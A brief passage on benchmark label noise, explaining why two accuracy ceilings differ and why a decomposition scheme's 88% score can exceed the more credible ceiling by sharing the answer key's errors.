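The two ceilings are about ten points apart because the review found far more wrong labels than independent mistakes would produce. The experts probably share some mistakes, so the lower ceiling is more believable. The decomposition scheme's 88% is slightly above that ceiling, which is possible only because the scheme repeats some of the key's mistakes. A scheme that was right on every claim would probably score slightly lower against this key.
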